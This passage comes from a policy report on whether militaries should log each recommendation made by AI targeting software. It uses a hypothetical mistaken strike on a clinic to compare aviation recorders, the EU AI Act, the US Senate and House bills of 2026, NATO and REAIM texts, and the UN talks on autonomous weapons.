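| Recorder for automated driving under UN Regulation 157 | The time of each switch between driver and system, each request to take over and each emergency manoeuvre, with the software version | Was a person or the software driving? |
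| "Ethical black box" for robots (a proposal) | A continuous record of what the robot sensed, its internal state and what it did | Why did the robot act as it did? |

Car crash recorders differ most from the aviation model. Independent experts investigate few road crashes, and the data often end up in insurance disputes, lawsuits and prosecutions. A 2015 American law makes the data the property of the car's owner or lessee, and others generally need consent or a court order to read them. Recorders can evidently remain compulsory without any promise of protection from blame. But drivers can't easily avoid having their braking recorded, while a reviewer who fears prosecution can avoid creating a record by not opening a file.

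Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways and hand control back to the driver when they can't handle the conditions. Its recorder needs little data to show whether the software or the driver was in control, so a driver can't blame the software for a crash that happened after taking over. The recorder doesn't have to store sensor data. A targeting log built to this standard would show that a model recommended the clinic at 06:14 and that a colonel approved it at 07:41, but not that the database entry was eight years old.

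In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a recorder modelled on the flight data recorder. It would preserve much more of the evidence that the harbour investigators needed. Winfield and Jirotka wanted the record to help establish accountability and responsibility as well as causes, which goes beyond what Annex 13 allows an investigation to do. Their design suits a machine that acts on its own better than one that advises people. Even a perfect record of SiteRank's inputs and internal state would not show that the analyst believed a matching roof confirmed the building's use.

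### The EU AI Act, a logging rule for many kinds of system

The recorders so far each serve one kind of machine, but the European Union's AI Act requires logging for a whole class of software, which it calls high-risk and which includes many systems used in hiring, credit and policing. *Article 12*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the companies that provide them to keep the logs they control for at least six months. *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, places a similar duty on organisations that use the systems.

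None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. A system in use before its deadline is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

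For most systems, Article 12 of the EU AI Act describes what the log should help people do, such as identify risks, but doesn't specify its fields. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, the log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and which people verified the result. These requirements are the part of Article 12 most worth copying for targeting, because they tie a machine's suggestion to named reviewers. But they cover inputs only for matches, so a targeting log built the same way would omit the cases a model considered and didn't flag. Investigators need those cases to count the model's misses.

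*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and errors would not meet Article 12 where people and software work together. It proposes that logs also record when authority passes between them, where a person was supposed to check, and who was responsible for the final decision. No court has adopted this interpretation of the law, but it describes the harbour failure well.

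The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (*Article 2*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). One reason, given in *Recital 24* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is that public international law is the more appropriate framework for the use of lethal force. This reason is less convincing because international law does not require any such logs. As things stand, a European army choosing targets will not have to keep the records that will be required of a European company screening job applicants.

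The Act's logging requirement can still affect military software. If a company sells the same high-risk image-analysis system to police forces and armies, the Act requires the product to be capable of logging. The army would then receive software with a built-in recorder, but the Act would not require the army to keep the logs.

### Strikes are not accidents

Aviation's methods depend on accidents being rare. The NTSB took more than 17 months to publish its report on the door plug. By Stanley's count, American forces struck about 342 targets a day in the Iran war, so a board would have to choose which ones to study in that way. For the rest, the better model is the routine monitoring device on the Alaska aircraft. Airlines download data on ordinary flights from such devices to look for trouble before it causes an accident.

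Choosing cases to investigate is also harder than in aviation. An airliner crash leaves wreckage and a list of the missing, but a strike on the wrong building can look like a success. Pilots face the same danger as their passengers and want the same outcome, whereas the people harmed by a bad target recommendation are usually on the other side of a war and may have no way to complain.

The analogy with aviation is weakest on independence. The NTSB found that Boeing's failures had caused the accident and that the FAA's poor oversight had contributed. It sent eight recommendations to Boeing and eleven to the FAA. An officer who investigates a strike by their own command does not have comparable independence.

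Civil aviation has the same difficulty when a military is involved. In January 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Under Annex 13, the state where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, so Iran investigated what its own forces had done. A French laboratory read the recorders, but they held nothing about why a missile crew had taken the airliner for a threat. In its report, Iran attributed this largely to human error. Canada, which had lost many citizens and residents, objected that the report gave too little evidence. A targeting log would record the missile crew's side of such an event as flight recorders do the airliner's, but Iran would have held that log too.

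In March 2026, ICAO (2026) announced new standards meant to stop conflicts of interest from halting or compromising investigations of civil aircraft accidents. It cited recent accidents linked to suspected unlawful interference. No comparable body sets standards for inquiries into air strikes.

### Can one record serve both learning and punishment?

Suppose a safety investigator asks Colonel C-03 why he never looked at the tab that showed the entry's age, and he replies, "I never open it. Nobody here does." His answer would be very useful to the people who design the screen, but his lawyer would not want a prosecutor to hear it.

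Pilots' unions and individual pilots objected to the FAA's rule that cockpit voice recorders keep 25 hours of sound instead of two. They warned that the recordings could lead to discipline, lawsuits and prosecution, and some expected crews to censor themselves in the cockpit. The FAA replied that it may not use voice recordings to fine pilots or act against their licences, but conceded that it has no control over a recording once it returns the device to the airline. Pilots have worked with voice recorders since 1966 and have evidently kept talking, so I don't expect longer recordings to stop them.

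Prosecutors can obstruct learning more directly. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, parallel criminal or judicial proceedings are the most common reason for late accident reports, because some states suspend the safety investigation or restrict its access to evidence until the criminal case ends. The Justice Department reportedly opened a criminal investigation into the door plug within about two months. The NTSB heard from some Boeing staff who feared reprisals for speaking up. It noted that such a climate would discourage anyone who knew more about the plug from coming forward, though it is unknown whether anyone knew more.

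One solution is to separate the investigation meant for learning from the one that may lead to punishment, as the US Air Force already does after serious crashes. It first convenes a safety board, which can promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements to punish them. A second board then investigates for legal purposes and publishes a report. This board receives the wreckage analysis and recorder data from the first, but not the confidential statements, so it has to interview the witnesses again. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that the Air Force could withhold such statements from people who requested them under the Freedom of Information Act.

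The other solution is limited immunity. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes from pilots and others. Somebody who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid the FAA's penalty for it, but the scheme excludes accidents and crimes. Senator Kelly's bill in the U.S. Senate would create a military incident repository modelled on aviation safety reporting. This approach suits near misses, such as a clinic that a reviewer removed from the target list just in time. It suits lethal strikes much less well, because states have a duty to punish the gravest violations of the law of war and can't waive that duty in exchange for candour.

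Immunity can also unintentionally damage a prosecution. In September 2007, guards from the security company Blackwater shot and killed at least 14 civilians in Nisour Square, Baghdad. They gave statements to State Department investigators on the understanding that prosecutors would not use them. In 2009, a judge threw out the case because prosecutors had used the statements. An appeals court revived it in 2011, and a jury convicted four guards in 2014.

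A sealed log would reduce that risk. When American prosecutors charge somebody who has given a statement under immunity, they must show that their evidence came from a source independent of that statement. If an outside custodian received the log's hash at 08:00 on 12 May, and the colonel's first interview was on 16 May, the log can't have come from the interview.

For strikes, separate channels therefore look better than broad immunity. The automatic log, including the reviewers' clicks, would go to both investigations, much as recorder data go to both Air Force boards. The safety investigators would not share what people told them afterwards. Reasons that a reviewer typed before the strike are harder to place, since they resemble cockpit conversation but may be the best evidence of a crime. They should probably go to prosecutors too, because "strike anyway" is the sort of entry that Annex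 13's exception is meant to cover.

This arrangement costs more, and witnesses have to give their account twice. Reviewers still have an incentive to open fewer files, because prosecutors can still use the log to convict them. A confidential statement may also help the defence. If an analyst privately told the safety board that she had assured the colonel the site was checked, a fair trial might depend on the court hearing it. A judge would need the power to open the statement in such a case, and the board would have to warn the analyst of this before she spoke.

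## What has the United States required or proposed?

American law and Pentagon policy require many records about weapons, strikes and government decisions, but no general rule in force clearly requires a log of each target recommendation. Several bills introduced in 2026 would come closer to requiring one, but none sets a retention period for such logs. One of the strictest may not apply to software like SiteRank, because SiteRank recommends targets but is not a weapon.

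### The rules in place

On 24 February 2020, the Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI, one of which is that its AI should be "traceable". Under this principle, relevant staff should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and be able to audit its methods, data sources and documentation. The principle is mainly about how people build and run a system. It would require the department to know what data SiteRank's makers trained it on, but would not clearly oblige anyone to record that SiteRank gave one building a score of 0.91 on 12 May.

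The department issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012 and rewrote it in 2023. Its best-known rule requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. The directive covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets a person has selected. It excludes unarmed platforms and anything that isn't a weapon system. A missile that homes in on the harbour building would therefore fall under the directive, but the software that put the building on the list probably wouldn't.

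Two other policies apply once something seems to have gone wrong. Directive 2311.01 requires units to report credible information about possible law of war violations up the chain of command. Instruction 3000.17, from December 2023, governs how commands assess and respond to civilian harm. Both depend on someone noticing the harm. In the harbour case, no one had a reason to report anything until three days after the strike.

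The Federal Records Act applies most broadly. It requires agencies to keep "adequate and proper documentation" of their decisions and forbids destroying records except under a schedule approved by the National Archives. An approved strike is clearly a decision, but it is less clear whether the model's score is part of the documentation. The Archives' general schedules let agencies delete "intermediary" records, working material used only to create a later record, once they have the final version. A unit short of storage could treat the target folder as the final version and SiteRank's output as intermediary. That would be a weak reading, since the output also influenced the decision, but the act doesn't explicitly rule it out.

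The act is also hard to enforce. Wilfully destroying federal records can bring up to three years in prison, but carelessly losing them isn't a crime. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that private parties can't sue under the act to recover records wrongly removed from an agency. In 2012, ProPublica and the Seattle Times reported that many Army units had lost, destroyed or never kept field records from Iraq and Afghanistan, although the act applied throughout.

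### What the changes of 2025 and 2026 left standing

Only Congress can repeal the Federal Records Act, but a defense secretary can rewrite the other rules, which are department policies. Directive 3000.09 was evidently still in force in July 2026, since bills from that month would add to it or order an update. The civilian-harm policies also remain formally in effect, according to Just Security, but their staff and funding have shrunk drastically since early 2025. Lawmakers accused Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth of having "defunded, impeded" that work and warned that the administration may be breaking the law (Rose, 2026, *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say*). The effects of these cuts may already be visible in the military's report on civilian casualties in 2025, in which it acknowledges the largest incidents in years but leaves dozens of victims unaccounted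 for (Zahn, 2026, *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*).

The 2020 ethical principles are the least secure. A bill by Senator Adam Schiff, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would hold targeting AI to the principles as they stood on 1 January 2025, less than three weeks before President Trump returned to office. It would also make the Pentagon publish any revision 30 days before it took effect. Both provisions suggest that the drafters thought the principles might change. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth told officials to remove internal barriers to adopting AI, including by waiving requirements that don't come from statute. Those waivers wouldn't cover a logging rule set by statute, which is a good argument for putting one there.

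Congress passed up a chance to require records of targeting when it wrote the defence authorization act for 2026. LawAI, which studies law and AI, picks out five provisions on AI in the act, including a framework for assessing AI models and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons. None of the five is chiefly about records of targeting.

### Three Senate bills, clause by clause

Senator Mark Kelly introduced his bill on 4 June 2026, and Schiff introduced his four days later. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* is from the same period. The table compares what the bills would require. "Gap" means that a bill's text does not address the item.

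| | Kelly (S. 4682) | Schiff (S. 4697) | Gillibrand (S. 4656) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Autonomous weapons and any "artificial intelligence capability", which the bill doesn't define | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to generate, prioritise, recommend or engage targets | "High-consequence" AI, which expressly includes target recommendation for lethal operations |
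| What is recorded | Relevant target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions | The same, without the word "relevant", plus the designated commander | Gap: no contents listed |
| Purpose | Review, after an engagement, of whether the system met the bill's rules on human responsibility and lawful use | Review of compliance after an engagement | Oversight, investigation and after-action review |
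| Retention period | Gap | Gap | Gap: the system needs a way to retain records, but for no stated time |
| Access | Gap for the log; congressional committees receive classified briefings on incidents | Cleared department staff can audit the system; gap for the log | Gap |
| Penalty | Gap | The Pentagon must stop using a system that it can't certify as compliant | No approval for deployment without logging; gap after deployment |

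Kelly's and Schiff's clauses are nearly the same, and a record with very little detail could satisfy either. For the harbour strike, it might consist of the building's location, the words "matched depot profile, 0.91", and a note that A-12 accepted the recommendation and C-03 approved it. That covers target data, something that could pass for decision logic, and the operators' actions. It omits the age of the database entry. It also omits the change to the warning limit, unless T-31 counts as a "human operator" for a setting changed the day before. Kelly's version is even looser, because it applies only "to the maximum extent practicable".

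Both clauses also require enough detail for a "post-engagement" review. When a reviewer rejects a recommendation, no engagement follows, so the Pentagon could delete the record and arguably still comply. After-action reviewers need records of rejected recommendations to determine the model's true error rate. Replacing "post-engagement review" with "review, whether or not an engagement followed" would fix this.

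Schiff's addition of a named commander is of limited use because that commander may not be the person who approved the target. The bill defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking commissioned officer with operational or administrative command over the system. If a whole regional command uses the same platform, this officer could be the same general for thousands of strikes. A colonel approved the harbour target, and would appear in the record only if approving a target counts as an operator's action.

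A less prominent clause in Schiff's bill requires a system to give operators timely feedback on "the quality and sufficiency of the data inputs relied upon". This clause would have done more to protect the clinic. Software built to that standard should have shown the analyst that the depot label was eight years old, and it could hardly have let a user switch off the warning so easily.

Gillibrand's bill specifies what the records must make possible but not what they must contain. This requirement is harder to meet with a brief four-line record, since an investigator could point out that the record doesn't support an investigation. But the bill requires only one check. Before approving the system for operational deployment, an under secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs or a more senior official must find in writing that adequate logging mechanisms exist. If a unit later turned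 the logging off, it would go against the bill's purpose, but no clause specifies the consequences.

Gillibrand's requirement applies to approvals for deployment, and her bill does not explicitly require a review of systems already in the field. The Pentagon could therefore argue that Maven, which thousands of people already use, needs no new approval until it changes substantially. Schiff's bill, by contrast, orders a review of every covered system in use.

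### Is targeting software a weapon system?

Gillibrand's definition clearly covers SiteRank. It applies to AI "used in support of lethal targeting decisions" and explicitly includes both target recommendation and intelligence fusion. Fusion matters here because the harbour error came from combining a new image with an old label.

Kelly's definition also seems to cover SiteRank, which is an AI capability in any ordinary sense of the words. But that reading would also cover a chatbot that answers questions about military pay, and a Pentagon lawyer could use this to argue for a narrower one. The bill's official purpose and the heading of the section containing the records clause mention only autonomous weapons. Several of the design rules around the clause, such as the one on manual control when an enemy jams the system, make sense only for weapons. The broad reading is still better, because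 the clause refers to an autonomous weapon system "or" an AI capability, and the last words would otherwise add nothing. A short definition would avoid the argument. The drafting could also use another review, since the senator's published text refers in one place to "artificial incident capabilities".

Schiff's bill is the hardest to interpret. The functions it lists (creating, generating, prioritising and recommending targets) closely match what SiteRank does, but the list applies only to an autonomous or semi-autonomous *weapon system*, a term the bill doesn't define. The Pentagon usually defines a weapon system as a weapon together with the related equipment, services and personnel it needs. On a broad reading, that includes Maven, particularly since an operator can order a strike from the same screen that shows the recommendation. On a narrow reading, SiteRank is software on a server,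 separate from any weapon, and the bill's exception for systems "that are not weapon systems" exempts it.

Two more exceptions could matter even on the broad reading.

- The main requirements don't apply to unarmed platforms. If a model runs on board a surveillance drone that carries no missiles, its detections might escape the records clause.
- They don't apply to a system whose "sole purpose and outcome" is identifying potential targets without a person's further involvement. SiteRank probably falls outside this exception because it also ranks its results. A vision model that only draws boxes around trucks may fall within it, and then the required records would begin one step after the first possible mistake.

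Schiff's bill also defines an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select "or" engage targets without further human involvement, whereas Kelly's and Gillibrand's definitions use "select and engage". Taken literally, Schiff's wording makes a weapon system autonomous even if it only finds targets by itself. This may be deliberate, but it seems inconsistent with the exception for systems that only identify targets. The wording could also determine whether the bill's one explicit reference to logging applies. Officials must verify that a covered system provides "secure logging to enable traceability" before fielding it, but semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt from that review.

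The reporting duties Schiff proposes are broader than the recording duties, because the weapon-system limit and the exceptions don't apply to them. Twice a year, the Pentagon would have to give Congress after-action reports on significant uses of any AI it operates, including a detailed account of incidents that killed or injured civilians. The Pentagon could therefore have to explain SiteRank's role in the clinic strike without having been required to log what SiteRank recommended.

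Schiff's bill could also stop the use of a fielded system that doesn't keep the required records. Gillibrand's bill would bar the military from using certain weapons too, but its conditions for them don't mention logs. Schiff's bill would take effect 180 days after enactment, and the Pentagon would then have another 180 days to review its systems. If the secretary can't attest that a system complies, the department must "immediately cease all use" of it. But the plan that the secretary then sends to Congress may include a justification for "continued use" of the same system, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement to stop using it.

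The penalty also makes the interpretation of "decision logic", which is undefined, more important. A strict interpretation could force the Pentagon to switch off most of Maven, but a lenient one is more likely because the secretary decides what the phrase means.

### Checking targets without keeping a log

Representative Don Beyer's *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (H.R. 9729) would require the military to identify each commander or operator responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force that involves an autonomous weapon or an "artificial intelligence-enabled system". For five years, the person using the system would also have to verify each target with a second source, or with data that AI did not exclusively generate. The bill would exempt defences against missiles and other incoming weapons.

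The bill doesn't define an AI-enabled system, but "any use of force" involving one is broad enough to cover a bombing based on a SiteRank recommendation. The bill doesn't require logging, so a commander could report that somebody had verified every target, and an investigator would have no required record to check the report against.

The verification rule might not have saved the clinic either. A person had typed "naval supply depot" into the database years before, so the entry was not AI-generated, and the analyst could have cited it in good faith as the second source. But the same entry had caused the model's mistake. A rule requiring evidence the model had not already used would have been much stronger.

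Beyer's bill would require the Pentagon to report after a year on how much the new procedures had prevented or delayed uses of force. It would not require the report to say how many mistaken strikes the procedures had prevented, so Congress would learn more about the rule's drawbacks than about its benefits.

### The defence authorization bill for 2027

Few of these bills were likely to pass alone. Congress passes a defence authorization act every year, and members try to add their proposals to it. In June 2026, Kelly added a provision on human responsibility to the Senate's version, S. 4784, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

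According to Just Security's account of the Senate text, Section 1647 covers autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting, and requires that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The phrase is Kelly's, and the definition closely follows his. The section also draws on a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. It sorts systems into two tiers of risk, with a required level of human judgment for each. Section 1653 requires regulations that keep the use of force under an accountable human chain of command.

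Section 1647 would also create an incident repository to collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Section 6 of Kelly's bill lists the same categories, so that part appears to have made it into the committee's text. The association also reports that the Pentagon office that would test these systems faced a two-thirds cut in its proposed budget.

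The repository can't replace a log, because somebody has to recognise an incident before reporting it. Suppose SiteRank makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and the military finds out about 20 of the errors, so the repository holds 20 reports. Without a log of the other 980 recommendations, nobody could tell whether 20 errors was a lot. Kelly's original bill would at least cover some mistakes that reviewers stopped in time, since it requires reports when AI "selected" a target against the commander's intent, even if no attack followed. But it is again unclear whether a recommendation counts as a selection.

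The House bill, H.R. 8800, is less detailed but better defines which AI it covers. Section 1524, from Representative Sara Jacobs, would order an update of Directive 3000.09 to cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about the use of force. SiteRank does all three, whether or not it counts as a weapon. The updated directive would have to set requirements for auditability, traceability and accountability, but the Pentagon would write them and could make them narrow. Section 1502, also from Jacobs, would create a programme for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities in the department's AI.

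The full House passed its bill. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing it with the Senate committee's version in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, which suggests that the full Senate had not passed a bill. Negotiators then had to merge the two versions.

It is unconfirmed whether Kelly's records clause survived. Just Security's summary of section 1647 mentions the incident repository but no duty to keep target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions. The same article discusses the clause in Kelly's separate bill, so the summary would probably have included it if the committee had adopted it. The omission is a reason to doubt that the clause reached the negotiations, but it doesn't prove that the clause was dropped before then.

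The compromise text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, is dated 8 December 2026. At that date, both chambers still had to vote on it and the president had to sign it before it could become law. None of the section headings in its first two titles, on procurement and research, refers to records of targeting. This is weak evidence that the bill omits such rules, because the House and Senate had both put their main AI weapons clauses in much later titles. The text also refers to a joint explanatory statement, a document negotiators use to explain what they dropped and sometimes to ask the Pentagon for a report on the subject instead.

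### The argument over wording

Critics who want stronger rules think the 2026 proposals are too vague. A Just Security article finds that they give comparatively little guidance on which records the military must keep to reconstruct a decision, support an investigation or explain a death to a family. It adds that the bills mostly concern the final decision to use force, although AI can introduce a mistake much earlier, while staff are developing the target. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to put robust safeguards in the authorization act.

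Just Security is right that the bills are vague, but it overstates the problem when it says they do nothing about the response to civilian harm, such as investigations after a strike. Gillibrand's bill requires logs good enough for an investigation, and Schiff's requires an account of civilian casualties. Neither bill requires the military to investigate a given strike, which may be the article's point.

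The opposing case is mostly about speed and restraint, and less about logs themselves. Hegseth told senior officers in September 2025 that the military would no longer fight with "stupid rules of engagement". Just Security acknowledges that the military tends to balk at limits on the pace or scale of its operations. Two Army lawyers, Lieutenant General Charles Pede and Colonel Peter Hayden, put the worry more carefully in *Military Review* in 2021. They argued that two decades of fighting insurgents under tight restrictions had led people to mistake cautious policies for legal duties. They feared that commanders in a war against a major power would hesitate to do things that the law allows.

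Pede and Hayden's argument would also apply to AI records, though they were not writing about them. If a log has a field for a second source, lawyers may come to treat an empty field as a violation, even when a missile launcher was about to fire and no second source existed. A good rule would let the officer write "no time" without treating that entry as an admission of guilt.

Their concern applies much more to Beyer's verification rule than to automatic logging. Suppose a headquarters handles 1,000 targets a day and each second-source check takes 15 minutes. The checks would take 250 hours a day, or about 31 people working eight-hour shifts. If reviewers instead spent 20 seconds typing a reason for each decision, the total would be under six hours. The rest of the log would take none of the reviewers' time, because the software would write it.

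Former officers are also on both sides. Kelly is a retired Navy captain who flew combat missions in the 1991 Gulf War. His bill would protect operators who report that a system is unreliable or that its screen is confusing. An accurate log can protect an officer too, as Colonel K.'s case showed.

A better objection to detailed wording is that a list of fields in a statute would soon be out of date, as a yes-or-no entry for Maven would be by now. Congress could avoid this by setting the purpose, scope and retention period itself and requiring the Pentagon to publish the list of fields by a deadline. Gillibrand's bill does something similar for companies that supply advanced models. They would have to report a stolen model, or tampering with its data, within 72 hours of discovering it, and the Pentagon would have 90 days to issue guidance with examples of what to report. The Pentagon would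 have 180 days to issue regulations and guidance for the rest of the bill, including the logging requirement, but the bill doesn't require them to list what a targeting log should contain.

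## What have other states and international bodies asked for?

Other governments and international bodies have asked for "traceable" military AI for years, but they use the word in two senses. The first is that a force can trace how the system was built. For SiteRank, it would have to show what data the makers trained it on, how they tested it and who approved each version. The second is that a force can trace a particular output, such as the recommendation to strike the harbour building on 12 May. A force with perfect development files could still be unable to explain the clinic strike, because the fault lay in an old database entry, not in the model's training.

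Most of the official texts call for development records. A few refer to a system's outputs or operation, but they let each state decide what to store.

### NATO, the Political Declaration and Britain

NATO adopted six principles for defence AI in October 2021. Under the "explainability and traceability" principle, AI applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent", with the help of review methods and NATO or national verification and validation. People mostly do this work on a system as a whole, before or between operations. The principles cover decision support, so they apply to the version of Maven that NATO bought in 2025. But they are political commitments and don't specify anything to be logged.

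More than 50 states support the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. The declaration isn't binding either, but the State Department's explanation says it covers decision-support systems. It says states should develop military AI with methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation that are "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". This is close to the Pentagon's 2020 principle and has the same gap. An auditor could ask for the file on SiteRank's training images, but the provision doesn't call for a record of how long the colonel had the recommendation open.

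Britain's *JSP 936*, published in November 2024, is a directive that Ministry of Defence staff must follow, but it is not a statute. It implements principles from 2022, one of which requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI-enabled systems "and their outputs". Teams must assess and document a system's ethical risks throughout its life, and senior officers are responsible for making sure they do.

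*JSP 936* covers defence AI generally, so it should apply to ASGARD, a digital targeting system that British forces tested in Estonia in 2025. Human Rights Watch notes that the army received a prototype about four months after signing the contract, and that officials presented it as a way to cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. A team working on ASGARD could document the general risk that reviewers will trust it too much, but an investigator couldn't tell from that whether a particular reviewer had done so. The directive doesn't appear to list what a targeting log should contain, which is understandable because it also has to cover office software. The ministry could add a short annex for targeting without waiting for Parliament or a treaty.

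### REAIM and an Australian question

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) came somewhat closer to asking for records of use. The 2023 summit in The Hague produced a call to action that stressed human responsibility. The 2024 summit in Seoul produced a *Blueprint for Action*, which about 60 states endorsed. The Blueprint says relevant personnel should be able to "understand, explain, trace and trust the outputs" of military AI, including decision support.

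Nobody could trace an output such as SiteRank's score of 0.91 a month later unless somebody had stored the record, so the Blueprint seems to imply that a log is needed. But a government could reply that its reviewers trace outputs on the day, by clicking through to the sources, and that nothing in the text requires it to save the result. The Blueprint isn't binding, so nobody could force the government to accept the broader reading.

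Support has since shrunk. At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present backed the final document, and neither the United States nor China backed it.

The summits' expert body, the Global Commission, published *Responsible by Design* in September 2025. It advises armed forces to address law and ethics from the design stage onwards, for decision support as well as weapons. The advice is not binding. This approach would help with logging because a recorder is cheaper to include at the start than to add later, as airlines have found, but designers would still need somebody to tell them what to record.

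*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2021), an older Australian technical report by defence scientists and colleagues, puts the question better. It sorts the issues under five headings, each with a question, and the question for traceability is how the actions of AI are recorded. A project team that took this seriously would have to think about individual recommendations. However, the report offers a method for such teams and isn't official government policy.

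| Text | Does it bind? | Does it reach decision support? | What "traceability" mainly concerns | Does it name log contents for a strike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO principles (2021) | No | Yes | Review and testing of the system | No |
| Australian method (2021) | No | Yes | Recording what the AI does | It asks the question but sets no required list |
| Political Declaration (2023) | No | Yes | Development documents | No |
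| *JSP 936* (2024) | Inside the ministry | Yes | Risks and assurance over the system's life, with some attention to outputs | Apparently not |
| REAIM Blueprint (2024) | No | Yes | Outputs | No |
| UN rolling text on autonomous weapons (December 2025) | No | No | The word doesn't appear | No |
| UN draft report on autonomous weapons (July 2026) | No | No | How the weapon operates | None that the ICRC mentions |

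The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, a treaty that opened for signature in 2024, requires states to ensure that relevant information is documented for AI systems that could significantly affect human rights. It excludes matters of national defence, much as the EU AI Act does.

### How traceability entered the UN text on autonomous weapons

The UN's main talks on military autonomy take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) worked from 2024 to 2026 on the elements of a possible instrument on these weapons. The group's *Rolling text* (December 2025) covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks.

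SiteRank falls outside that definition because a colonel approves each strike. The text would have applied if he had given a drone a profile of naval depots and let it find and bomb one, since a weapon counts as autonomous even when a person sets the target's parameters. If both systems used the same vision model, a force would have duties under the text when the model's mistake led directly to a strike, but not when a person reviewed the model's output first, even for only 50 seconds.

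The December text doesn't mention logs, records or traceability. Its most useful clause for an investigator is that states "must" have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that may have broken the law of war. Many of the surrounding measures, including those against automation bias, use "should" instead. An internal investigation of an autonomous weapon would be difficult without a log, so the clause gives a state a good reason to keep one but doesn't require it. "Internal" also means that the armed force could investigate itself.

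By July 2026, paragraph 39(c) of the draft set requirements of "predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability" for how these weapons operate, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). That is closer to a particular attack than the wording in the Political Declaration, which is about development. But the paragraph was one of the draft's life-cycle requirements, so a state might have met it by showing that a weapon could produce a trace, without having to keep the trace from each attack.

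The group held the final session of its 2024–2026 mandate from 31 August to 4 September. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft dated 3 September and no formal session on the final morning. Diplomats told Reuters that day that American and Russian opposition had put the outcome in doubt (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). The group did adopt a report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's later statement.

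According to the Washington Post, as relayed in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), the United States and Russia forced a requirement for humans to review AI-selected targets out of the agreement. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), published by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, cites the Post as reporting that the cuts also removed the requirement that systems operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way. The Post also reported that each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and that smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits.

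Neither account mentions what happened to traceability, which was in the same subparagraph as predictability and reliability. The loss of the review requirement may matter more for recordkeeping. If a state has to review each target, an inspector can ask for evidence of the review. Without that duty, a log without a reviewer's name doesn't show that anyone broke the rule.

Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the September report failed to reflect the full progress of the talks but was still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

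### The November review conference

The treaty's members met in Geneva in November to decide whether to start those negotiations. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). That was not enough to start negotiations, because the members decide by consensus.

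*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the text on the screen was a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

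The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to develop an instrument. States will then decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The conference's Swiss president defended this plan as a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks. Løvold thinks the plan gives the United States and Russia a veto over any binding rule, and he seems right, since consensus gives every member a veto.

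The result changes very little for target recommendations. The mandate doesn't require states to record anything. Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would not have covered SiteRank, Lavender or most of what Maven does. At best, a traceability clause in such a treaty could have given lawyers a model for rules on decision-support systems.

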